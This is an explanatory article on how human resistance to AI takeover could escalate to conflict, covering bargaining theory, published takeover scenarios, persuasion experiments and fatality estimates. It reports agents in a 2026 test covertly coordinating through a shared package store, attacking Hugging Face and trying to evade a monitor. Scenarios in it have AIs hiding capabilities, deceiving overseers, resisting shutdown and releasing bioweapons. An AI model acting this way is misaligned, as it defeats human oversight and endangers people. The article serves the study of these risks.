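# Human resistance to AI control and how it could escalate to conflict: scenarios, models and historical analogies

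## The two sides, the possible outcomes and the basic tools

If AI systems tried to take power from people or coerce them, people might resist. Resistance means any attempt to stop, refuse or reverse AI control, such as workers declining to cooperate, engineers shutting a system down or soldiers attacking data centers. An AI takeover occurs if AI systems gain control that people cannot undo, with or without violence. People and AI systems have not yet fought a conflict of this kind, so researchers borrow most of their tools from the study of human wars.

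The idea goes back to *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter from the writer Samuel Butler to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler called for "war to the death" against every machine. He added that if people objected that this was no longer possible, it would prove that their servitude had already begun.

The modern argument starts with the goals of AI systems. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect AI companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning human-level systems that make and carry out long-term plans on their own. They argue that such systems will be misaligned by default. The systems will pursue goals that people do not want, which will put the two sides in strategic competition. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives the reasons. AI systems learn their goals in training rather than having developers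 write them in, so the goals can differ from what the developers intended. Almost any goal is also easier to reach with more resources and when no one else can switch the system off. The argument depends heavily on misalignment being the default, because the competition need not begin if developers find a reliable way to instil the goals they intend.

### What could follow a refusal

A refusal could lead to at least five outcomes, and a single crisis could pass through several of them.

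- Submission: people give in, or drift into obedience. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes a society that depends on AI for so long that it loses its survival skills and cannot agree to switch the systems off.
- Settlement: the two sides accept terms. People might let AI systems own property and make contracts, so that both gain more from trade than from fighting.
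- Limited conflict: the sides fight within bounds, usually to get better terms later. AI agents might disable one company's servers and leave the hospitals alone.
- Total war: each side tries to incapacitate the other completely. People bomb data centers while AI systems answer with drones and engineered diseases.
- Self-inflicted harm: resistance injures the people who resist. A government cuts the power to stop a rogue AI (one that operates outside human control and against human interests), and patients on life support die.

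People might knowingly accept harm to themselves to stop a hostile AI. Gruetzemacher proposes three grades of response, each more harmful to people than the last. The mildest consists of monitoring more closely, isolating the affected systems and using other AI systems against the hostile one. In the middle grade, governments shut down networks and deny the AI computing power. In the most severe, they shut off electricity and halt production, accepting catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse.

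### Why relative power matters

Goldstein treats power as a side's chance of winning a war, written w. There is little to decide at either extreme. People switch off an AI whose w is close to zero, and Goldstein compares an AI whose w is close to one to a person stepping on an anthill. Two sides normally have a reason to bargain because war would destroy things they both want. As the gap in power grows, the stronger side loses less from war, until it has almost nothing to gain from a deal.

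Most models therefore cover the wide middle range, where AI systems have roughly human-level power. Such systems could carry out cyberattacks, drone attacks or chemical and biological terrorism, but could not count on winning. Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems that have this much power, have goals that conflict with people's and can reason strategically, meaning they anticipate what others will do and plan accordingly.

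Emergency planners make a similar distinction at the top of the range. Gruetzemacher takes his definition of lost control from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which covers cases where regaining control is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". A response plan is useful only in the first kind of case. For the second, he recommends work done in advance, such as physical shutdown controls for energy systems that only people can operate, in the hope of making recovery extremely costly rather than impossible. If he is right, w depends on what people have built and whether they left themselves a way to turn it off, as well as on how clever the AI is.

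### Can either side act as one?

Talk of a war between "humanity" and "AI" assumes that each can act as a single party. The formal model in Salib and Goldstein's article has two players, a unified humanity and a single AGI, and each either attacks or ignores the other. The essay *From Conflict to Coexistence* objects that this oversimplifies the situation. The objection is hard to dismiss on the human side, since states and companies compete with one another and some people might do better under the AI than under their present rulers.

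Goldstein answers that the structure of the game matters more than that of the players. He intends his analysis to hold for one superintelligent agent, for a swarm of identical weaker ones, and for a union, corporation or government of different AI systems. He also sets aside the motives of particular leaders and interest groups, because he thinks nobody can forecast them. That is reasonable for a forecast, but it leaves out a cause of war that worries him. Later in the same paper he suggests that politicians might start a war on AI systems to distract from conflict among humans, after those systems have displaced many workers.

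He sketches how separate AI systems might come to act together. They could begin with small joint actions, such as strikes at companies that employ AI workers. Next they could pool money, perhaps in cryptocurrency, for research that makes them all more capable, and make joint decisions by online poll. A bigger step would be to fund police forces that protect ordinary AI systems from rogue humans and rogue AIs. Those forces might grow until they could hold off a small state, and at that point they could also collect taxes by threat of force. Very large corporations run by AI systems could also become this powerful.

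Goldstein thinks none of this is necessary for a war. AI systems with few or no rights inside human states could start a civil war, and might fight it as loosely coordinated guerrillas. He thinks this would be most likely in a state with weak political institutions, because research on human civil wars finds such states especially vulnerable. If the AI side won, it would have its own state, and later wars could be between states.

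All of these routes depend on coordination. Goldstein uses the strategist Thomas Schelling's example of a mob of twenty, which can overpower a man with six bullets only if its members can act together. He suggests that people keep many different AI designs in use, so that the systems reason differently and are less able to coordinate.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 many AI agents worked together without being asked to. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as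 proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Many had an impossible task because the specified flaw did not offer a way in.

One agent in that position noticed that the others were fetching software packages from the same internal store. It could create folders there that the others could see, so it wrote a request for help as a folder name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

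The agents divided the work. One with a large remaining budget sent out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of the total while it was active, and the agents that took them on often delegated parts to others. They adopted words such as HOLD and VETO to protect shared files. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Some also gave up their own chances to help the group, leaving behind scripts near the end of their runs that would report how the scoring worked, information they could never use themselves. This cooperation developed within days and is close to the pooled research in Goldstein's second step.

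The agents also got in each other's way. One allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, heard none and went ahead. Others complained that someone had overwritten their files, or confidently predicted system resets that never came. METR did not see them find a general way to fool the scorer. They spent much of their effort trying to evade a second AI that they believed would read their records to see how they had obtained the flag, but OpenAI had not set one up. Within hours of opening the message board, they had learned to compute flags that they could have used to pass.

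AI agents can organize on a large scale without a government or even permission. It is less clear how far this extends to other AI systems. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and METR suggests this may explain how they understood messages that look like gibberish to a person. One researcher also told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. This fits Goldstein's hunch that variety would make coordination harder, but nobody ran the same test with a mixed population.

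The incident is much weaker evidence about the agents' aims. METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the scorer. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and task solutions or other agents' records were the main motive for about 30. 21 mentioned helping their peers in their reasoning. These counts come from AI analysts whose work the investigators did not have time to check closely. Still, the agents wanted to pass a test, and nothing in the counts looks like a wish to rule anyone. The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, and METR found none that tried to alert a human.

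The agents also resisted little when people intervened. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13, and some of those still running noted the error messages and decided to wait. In that sense this was the easy case, in which people switch off a weak AI. But it took more than one try. On July 6, after an earlier group of agents had caused an outage, OpenAI replaced the package store and wiped the messages on it, and two days later new agents were communicating through the replacement. OpenAI has also reported that agents broke into more of its own systems after July 13, a period METR did not examine. METR also did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. One of its investigators, in a personal post titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the episode "a major warning shot". That seems right as a judgment about ability, since a group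 with hostile goals could use the same methods.

### A small game

Many arguments about whether humans and AI systems would fight rely on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The basic tool is the payoff matrix, a table that lists what each player gets from every combination of choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives an example with two people, Bill and Rose. Bill's cap is blue and Rose's is red, and each likes the other's color better. Each can give their cap to the other or keep it. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2, so both caps together are worth 3. In each cell below, Bill's payoff comes first.

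| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Bill gives | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Bill keeps | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose gives, Bill gets 2 by giving and 3 by keeping. If she keeps, he gets 0 by giving and 1 by keeping. Keeping is better for him whatever she does, which makes it his dominant strategy. The same holds for Rose. So both keep their caps and get 1 each, although a swap would have given them 2 each.

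That outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If Bill switches to giving while Rose keeps, his payoff drops from 1 to 0. The swap is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by keeping their cap. If "keep" is replaced with "attack" and "give" with "hold back", the table describes two sides that fight even though both would prefer peace.

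A game can have an equilibrium without a dominant strategy. Suppose a court imposes a fine of 2 on anyone who takes a cap without handing one over. A player who keeps while the other gives then gets 1 instead of 3. Bill now does better to give if Rose gives (2 against 1), but still does better to keep if she keeps (1 against 0). The swap and the standoff are both equilibria, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Bill needed to know only his own payoffs in the original game, but now he also has to predict what Rose will do. A human and an AI may find it much harder to predict each other than Bill and Rose would.

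Real players do not always reach the equilibrium. In 1950 the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game with the same structure as the first table a hundred times in a row. The pair did not always choose the equilibrium move, which corresponds to keeping the cap in that table. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, replied that a long series is a different game from a single round, and that people cannot reason backwards through a hundred moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that he did not think the result showed that keeping the cap would be irrational for someone who plays only once.

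## What people do in published takeover scenarios

Unlike the players in a payoff matrix, people in most published takeover scenarios never get a move, or get one too late to matter. There are four main reasons: people don't notice what is happening, the AI strikes before they can react, it persuades them or buys them off, or they depend on AI too heavily to refuse. Most scenarios combine several of these. Few spend more than a sentence or two on resistance, because they are mainly meant to show how people could lose control.

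### Secret preparation and a sudden strike

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the classic takeover scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014). The AI prepares in secret while it behaves well, then strikes openly once people can no longer stop it. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, lists the abilities this would take. Bostrom's AI designs better AI, hacks software around the world, manipulates people and develops cheap weapons that can overpower armies. It also plans well enough to avoid any attempt that people might detect and stop. People could therefore resist only during the preparation, when they see no reason to, because the AI's chance of winning, w, is already close to 1 by the time they see a reason.

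Karnofsky thinks AI systems could win without being smarter than people, because there could be so many of them. He adapts estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Training the first human-level AI might take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy might take 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or some 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population. These figures are illustrative and assume the AI arrives around 2036. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money and rent more hardware.

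Such a population is vulnerable because people could attack or switch off the few places that house most of the servers. Karnofsky's AIs therefore need a "headquarters" that is safe from shutdown. Human allies could rent one for them. The AIs could also pretend to do ordinary work on a company's servers while using the servers for their own plans, or defend some territory with drones they already operate. If the headquarters grew strong enough, governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. People have longer to resist here than in Bostrom's story, and they may well know that something is wrong. But they might not know how large the threat is until attacking it looks too dangerous.

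The agents in the Hugging Face attack organized on a company's own systems, which makes that part of the scenario easier to believe. But AIs building factories in secret would have to stay hidden for far longer than those agents did.

### Too dependent to refuse

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes two scenarios that he considers more likely than a catastrophe caused by one malicious system that surprises its makers. In the first, companies and governments use machine learning to pursue whatever is easy to measure. For example, police forces improve their statistics by suppressing complaints and hiding their failures. Most people get richer for a while, and they may never reach a point where they agree that things have gone wrong. Christiano expects some resistance from populist reform movements, but thinks they will mostly push in unhelpful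 directions. Some states may actually slow down, but they then fall behind economically and militarily.

The second story ends abruptly. Some AI systems seek influence and behave well as long as that is the best way to get it. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off a chain of failures from which people cannot recover. People could also lose control quietly. Military leaders issue an order and find that the automated forces ignore it. They panic and fight back hard, but they lose because their response depends on the same kind of machinery.

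In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose power even if no AI seeks it. They argue that states and companies serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, a share that has barely moved in a century, and governments rely on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems do this work better, competition pushes every company and state to use them. People then lose their means of resisting one after another. Strikes matter less when AI can replace the strikers. Automated weapons may not refuse to fire on a crowd, as soldiers can. A state with enough AI might also predict unrest and stop it before it starts.

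Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could not easily stop the process by noticing it and coordinating, because each remedy would meet obstacles from another part of society. Voters might use the state to protect jobs, for instance, but companies that profit from replacing workers would spend some of the profit on influencing the state and public opinion. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

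The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in takeover scenarios are little more than onlookers and that every feedback loop makes the danger worse. He thinks societies are unlikely to fall under machine rule without a serious attempt at revolt, and he points to resistance that has already begun, including screenwriters' strikes, hunger strikes and efforts to sabotage AI training data. The workers whom AI displaces are also often skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than earlier victims of automation. Jedlička also thinks the worst upheaval could come before advanced AI does, because people act on what they expect. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who fear a collapse cause one.

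Jedlička's criticism is fair, though Kulveit and colleagues do discuss revolution. They expect it to fail against automated police and armies, so the disagreement is largely about timing. A political backlash has far more force while governments still need human soldiers and taxpayers than it does afterward. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a backlash, but weaker reasons to expect it to come early enough or succeed. He concedes that the machine-breaking revolts of the early nineteenth century often had only short-lived direct effects.

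### Persuaded or bought off

The best-known recent scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one of its two endings, called "race", the United States deploys a misaligned AI widely because it fears losing to China. The AI uses superhuman planning and persuasion to make the rollout go smoothly. Some people keep working against it, but they end up discredited, and the AI gains enough influence over the government that a shutdown becomes very unlikely. *AI 2027* remarks that the AI's task is not very hard, because people wanted the rollout anyway.

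In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs offer potential allies money and promise to treat them better after the takeover. They also threaten political leaders and heads of companies. Christiano expects many people to sympathize with the AI systems.

Two large experiments from 2026 suggest how well persuasion might work. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. AI moved people 5.9 points further than professional fundraisers did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, done paid research and stood to win up to £1,000. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking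 to a human, depending on which group the human came from.

The same team also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and one with an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

AI seems to have won mostly by saying more, with about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters they had coached. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Among people the researchers surveyed again after five to ten months, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

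All of those people had agreed to a conversation in which someone would argue with them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to quiet manipulation. They gave a chatbot they had built to 3,160 American voters for everyday use. For one group, it secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. A second group used an ordinary version and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. On a yes-or-no measure of support, eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved people by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 21 points.

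The secret arguments rarely came up because only about 3.4% of the conversations in the stealth group touched on basic income. Some 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Those who did barely changed their views. Users in the stealth group were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and to think it was trying to persuade them. They were less willing to recommend it, though they used it about as much as everyone else.

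Together the experiments count against a takeover in which chatbots lull whole populations without anyone noticing. Velez and colleagues deliberately restrained their chatbot, and a determined company or AI could push harder, but users would then notice more easily. The results are more worrying for persuasion in the race ending of *AI 2027*, where the AI needs a limited number of officials and executives to cooperate. They consult it openly and at length, and already lean toward what it wants. An adviser who talks to the same official every day can renew an effect before it fades, though neither team tested this. The teams also didn't ask anyone to give up something vital or to trust an AI that others were calling an enemy. An AI could also use bribes and threats, which can work without changing anyone's opinion.

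### When people fight back

People resist successfully in the other ending of *AI 2027*, called "slowdown". The leading company, OpenBrain, discovers that its best model, Agent-4, is misaligned, and shuts it down. The government then combines the country's leading AI projects and brings in outside overseers. Almost no fighting is necessary, because people act while only one company has the AI.

The AI Futures Project has revised parts of *AI 2027*. When the scenario came out, its authors' median dates for advanced AI ranged from 2028 to 2035, and the group has since moved its forecasts in both directions. A change to the plot matters more here. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which Steven Veld wrote for the group in January 2026, OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, and the story of Agent-4's shutdown is different. One reader's comment praised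 the new scenario for exploring what happens if Agent-4 resists and the US government acts competently. The correction is useful because an AI able to take over the world might well be able to make trouble for the company trying to switch it off.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, also criticizes the scenario's race ending. In that ending, an AI called Consensus-1 covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels until people get in its way. In mid-2030 it secretly releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill survivors in bunkers and submarines. Buterin objects that only one side has AI superpowers in this scenario. He argues that if people had advanced AI too, a biological attack would be far from certain to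 succeed.

Karnofsky's answer to this kind of argument is that a balance of power among AI systems protects people only if some of the systems are really on their side. If the AIs would rather cooperate with one another, the defenders' own systems become part of the threat, and the outcome depends on the total strength of AIs relative to that of people. So Buterin's defense works only if people can build AI that stays loyal under pressure. Having several companies with equally capable models would not be enough if the models were all equally misaligned.

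The human side may be divided too. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", consisting of entrepreneurs and of workers whose living depends on AI, facing a resistance of people who have lost jobs or autonomy. Much of the fighting would then be between people, and it could begin without any AI wanting a war. An AI that did want one would already have potential human allies.

The scenarios differ most in how long people have to act.

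| Scenario | When people could resist | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | During the secret preparation | They see no need to, and the open strike comes when they can no longer stop it |
| Karnofsky | Before the AIs secure a headquarters | Human allies and faked work hide the danger, and an attack later looks too costly |
| Christiano, slow version | Over many years | Reform movements push in the wrong direction, and states that slow down fall behind |
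| Christiano, sudden version | Before many systems fail together | Leaders respond, but through automated institutions that no longer obey |
| Kulveit and colleagues | While states and companies still need people | Strikes, protest and revolt gradually lose their force |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Before the AI has a hold on the government | Opponents lose credibility, and a biological attack later kills everyone |
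| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | When the company finds that Agent-4 is misaligned | The company shuts it down |
| Veld | When the company finds that Agent-4 is misaligned | Agent-4 resists, and rival AIs compete for control |

### Would warning signs unite people?

Karnofsky expects some warning signs before an AI takeover, but he doubts they would be enough for people to stop it. Many readers of these scenarios object that people would see trouble coming and join forces. Karnofsky answers that human civil wars and revolutions have warning signs too, and people still go from not fighting to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to act together and win. The AIs in his scenario behave like a population ready to rebel. They avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail, and meanwhile they make themselves useful, so their numbers and power grow. A few get caught stealing or lying, but not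 often enough to make the world give up AI.

Christiano adds that fixing the problem may be expensive, so people may not respond until they get a clear warning. But if they are good at catching small failures early, they may never have a medium-sized one that frightens them into doing more.

Karnofsky's comparison explains why the warnings might be faint better than it explains why people would lose. If rebels can organize quickly, so can their opponents, and people have often mobilized suddenly in politics. The AIs' advantage in his story is that they choose when to act. But they must still know that enough other AIs will join in, which is difficult for human rebels and may or may not be easier for AI systems. The Hugging Face attack suggests it could be easier, at least for copies of a single model.

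The objection also depends on people interpreting the warnings in the same way. Jedlička notes that prominent AI researchers already range from very optimistic to very pessimistic, and that money shapes much of the debate. In response to the same incident, one government could shut its systems down while another builds stronger ones for defense.

### How many people would die

An AI takeover does not have to involve mass killing. Christiano describes bloodless versions in which AI systems gain power legally or by deception. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research notes in the comments on his essay that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that avoiding bloodshed is often best for the people who carry them out. He thinks killing large numbers of people early in *AI 2027* would have hurt the AI's chances, because it could have provoked a stronger response while the AI was gaining power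 anyway. By the time it did kill everyone, the killing made almost no difference to its success.

That essay, *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), has the most detailed estimates. Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power, and guesses that on average about half of the people alive would die, with about a 25% chance that everyone would. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, so the figures are most useful for showing which assumptions matter. He separates three causes of death.

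The largest risk of mass death comes after the takeover, when the fighting has ended. AIs or their successors expand their industry across the planet and might boil the oceans or dismantle the biosphere for materials. Greenblatt estimates about a 25% chance that this expansion kills a large share of people, including a 15% chance of extinction. On average, he expects it to kill about 30% of people.

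The takeover itself is the next largest cause of death. AIs might kill people to win or to secure their hold on power, and failed takeover attempts along the way might kill many more. If industrial expansion does not cause extinction, Greenblatt expects these causes to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. He thinks weaker AIs would probably kill a larger share, because they would be less sure of winning otherwise. People who prepare to resist therefore face a trade-off. Being harder to defeat makes a takeover less likely to succeed, but it may also give an AI that does attack more reason to kill them.

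The last cause is an AI that actively wants to kill people or change them beyond recognition, perhaps because of a quirk of its training. Greenblatt gives this an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction.

Greenblatt does not put the industrial death toll higher because keeping people alive would take so few of the AIs' resources. Moving people into shelters might delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach in space. Even a weak motive to spare people might therefore be enough. AIs might care slightly about people, or might expect others, such as aliens they meet later, to reward them for sparing people. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that some such motive exists and, if it does, about a 20% chance that it fails to help, for instance because rival AIs are racing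 one another. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that a motive exists and is enough.

Many of the replies attack this step. One commenter compares the AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05. The shopper spends the whole budget on peaches rather than 1% of it on apples. A billionth of the reachable universe is still an enormous amount, and an AI that cared slightly about people might always have a better use for it. Greenblatt replies that he means a kind of caring that is willing to make small sacrifices, and that people show it all the time. Later in the discussion, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%, and his estimate for something like extinction to about 25%.

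In another reply, a commenter argues that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would have to fear missiles, sabotage and a rival AI, so a killer virus would make the rest of its plan much simpler. Human coup leaders hold back from mass killing because they want people to rule over, and an AI might not want that. Another commenter suggests that an AI could take power most quickly by tricking governments into a nuclear war. Greenblatt answers that a large nuclear exchange would probably kill fewer than a quarter of people.

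In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin estimates that a successful AI takeover would kill about 89% of people on average, compared with Greenblatt's 50%. His main reason is human resistance. If AI industry started to boil the oceans, he argues, people would fight desperately, and either they would stop the AI before it had a decisive advantage or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. He sees few stable outcomes in which an AI kills billions and then tolerates the survivors. He also expects deaths to rise suddenly once hospitals, power grids and armies fail.

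Levin is probably right that people would fight back as the oceans boiled. But his argument works only if they keep fighting until the AI has killed nearly all of them, and if the AI prefers that to accepting a surrender. Defeated peoples have often surrendered well before that point, and victors have often accepted.

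## Why two sides fight when a settlement would cost both less

When a war ends in surrender, both sides have suffered heavy losses to reach terms, such as a transfer of territory, that they might have agreed on at the start. The political scientist James Fearon explained why they fight anyway in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Many researchers now start from his explanation, and Goldstein applies it to humans and AI.

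Fearon argues that even a state that expects to gain more from war than it loses would do better with a deal that gave it as much without the damage. Its opponent would prefer that deal too. The common view that states fight when they expect a net gain therefore doesn't explain why they fail to settle. The lack of a world government doesn't explain much either, because fighting is a destructive way to settle a dispute whether or not anyone forbids it. A proper explanation has to show what keeps the two sides from reaching the deal. Fearon sets aside irrational leaders and leaders who start wars whose harm falls on other people. He thinks both matter, but he wants to know whether war would still happen without them.

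### The deals that both sides prefer to war

Fearon's simplest example has two players who can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. They can fight instead, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of the whole $100. Fighting is worth $30 to each player on average (half of $100, minus $20). Both do better than fighting with any split that gives each more than $30, such as $31 and $69.

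The same reasoning works for humans and an AI. Let the resources they are competing for add up to 1. The AI would win a war with chance w, and the war would destroy a share d of the resources. On average the AI gets w(1−d) from fighting, so it accepts any share at least that large. Humans win with chance 1−w and expect (1−w)(1−d). They accept any deal that leaves them at least that much, which means they will let the AI have up to 1−(1−w)(1−d). The bargaining range is everything in between:

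w(1−d) ≤ the AI's share ≤ 1−(1−w)(1−d)

If w is 0.5 and d is 0.2, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. (Goldstein's paper gives the upper end as (1−w)(1−d), which is what humans expect to get from war, not the most they would let the AI have.)

The width of the range is always d. If the AI has a 0.8 chance of winning, both sides prefer a settlement that gives it between 0.64 and 0.84 to war. Those terms are much better for the AI, but the range is still 0.2 wide. In this model, the balance of power determines how much each side gets, but not whether they fight. A more destructive war widens the range, because avoiding it preserves more for the two sides to divide.

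*War as a Commitment Problem* (Robert Powell, 2006) argues that two sides can have a deal they both prefer to war even when the prize seems impossible to split, as it might if an AI cared about nothing short of complete control. They could draw lots for the whole prize, with the odds set at each side's chance of winning a war. Each would have the same chance as in a war, so the draw would also suit a side that likes to gamble, and the winner would get an undamaged prize. But the loser of the draw could still start the war. Powell concludes that rational sides fight for two basic reasons, either because they have different information about the war they would fight or because they can't trust each other to keep a deal.

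### Disagreement about who would win

In the example above, both sides knew w. Now suppose each side makes its own estimate of its chance of winning. The two estimates add up to 1 if both are right, but to more than 1 if both sides are optimistic, and each side then asks for a larger share. Each side wants at least its own estimate times (1−d), so the available resources can cover both demands only if the two estimates add up to no more than 1/(1−d).

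With d at 0.2, that limit is 1.25. An AI that puts its chance of winning at 0.7 demands at least 0.56, and humans who put theirs at 0.6 demand at least 0.48. The demands add up to 1.04, so no deal exists and they fight. If the AI's estimate were 0.6 instead, the demands would add up to 0.96 and a deal would be possible. Some shared optimism doesn't rule out a deal, because both sides want to avoid the damage.

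Goldstein expects humans and AI to disagree unusually widely about their chances of winning a war, partly because such a war would be hard to predict. Nobody knows how to turn an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory. The two sides might fight over data and networks instead of land, using methods with little track record, and biological weapons might not harm an AI. They would have no earlier war between humans and AI to learn from. Developers also can't reliably read an AI's plans from its inner workings, and a system that behaves predictably in tests may do something surprising elsewhere. AI systems may also make decisions far faster than people, and it is hard to say how much that would help them.

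Some of this has become harder since he wrote. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities AI systems need for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. People with good access to the same systems can also disagree about them. For the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff saw a private version of the company's August report and a lot of other internal data. They agreed with Anthropic that its models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe but, unlike the company, thought the models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. Neither case is about fighting, and the chance of winning a war would be harder to estimate than these abilities or risks.

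Two sides that find a war hard to predict might still agree on the odds, though, if both look at the same unclear evidence and judge their chances to be even. Goldstein recognizes this and gives three further reasons to expect disagreement. AI systems may analyze evidence in ways people don't. Many people may assume that AI systems will always be docile tools, and so think humans are certain to win. Both sides also have reasons to bluff.

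Human overconfidence alone could start a war. Humans who feel certain of winning demand at least 0.8 when d is 0.2. That leaves at most 0.2 for the AI, which will fight if it puts its own chance of winning above 0.25. The AI could therefore choose war even if it thinks it will probably lose.

### Why the two sides don't compare notes

If two sides disagree because each knows something the other doesn't, they could share what they know and settle. Fearon thinks the real puzzle is why they don't. He answers that each side wants a good deal as well as peace, and can often get a better deal by exaggerating its strength. At other times a side does better to hide its strength, because revealing a plan of attack could ruin the plan.

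Japan and Russia were in this position before their war of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to well over 100 percent. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own, largely untested army had improved. Most historians think the Japanese government would have accepted a compromise. But Russia had no reason to believe a Japanese official who boasted about the army, and Japan couldn't prove the army's strength by explaining how it planned to win.

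An AI could be in Japan's position. People have published a great deal about their own armies, power grids and politics, and an AI can read all of it. People know much less about what the AI can do. The AI may also have reasons to hide its abilities, since a frightening test result could lead its developers to restrict it or shut it down. The Hugging Face agents tried to hide their methods from an imagined monitor.

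A side can't prove its strength just by talking about it. In Fearon's model, a side that loses nothing by announcing its strength will say whatever gets it the better deal, so its opponent learns nothing. German leaders reasoned this way in July 1914 and discounted Russia's warning that it would defend Serbia. The German foreign secretary expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg." To be believed, a side has to do something that a weaker or less determined side would avoid, such as mobilizing its troops, which can itself start a war. An AI that wanted people to take it seriously might have to shut down part of a power grid. Fearon notes that a rising state may even fight to show that it is stronger than others think, and an AI whose opponents felt certain of victory would have the same motive.

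Whether two sides can avoid war depends partly on what they hide from each other. *Causes of War*, a survey of the research by Baliga and Sjöström (2024), compares a side that hides how much it minds the losses from fighting with a side that hides how strong it is. If only the attitude to losses is secret, a mediator can propose dividing the resources in proportion to strength, and both sides will accept. If strength is secret, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. A strong side will insist on a large share, but if a side could get one just by claiming to be strong, weak sides would make the same claim. To deter them, a demand for a large share has to carry a real risk of war. At least in this model, hidden AI capabilities are therefore more dangerous than hidden AI goals, which makes better tests of those capabilities more valuable.

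Goldstein calls his analysis a worst case because war may happen even if both sides play their best strategies, but not all of his reasons fit that description. By Fearon's strict standard, rational parties with the same information reach the same estimate of their chances of winning, so an overconfident human or an AI with strange methods of analysis is making a mistake. War is hardly less likely when a disagreement comes from a mistake. Fearon suspects that such mistakes may cause more disagreements about strength than secrets do, and he knows of no clear case in which leaders concluded from an opponent's toughness in a crisis that their own side was less likely to win. But the source of the disagreement affects the remedy, because people can correct their own overconfidence without the AI's help.

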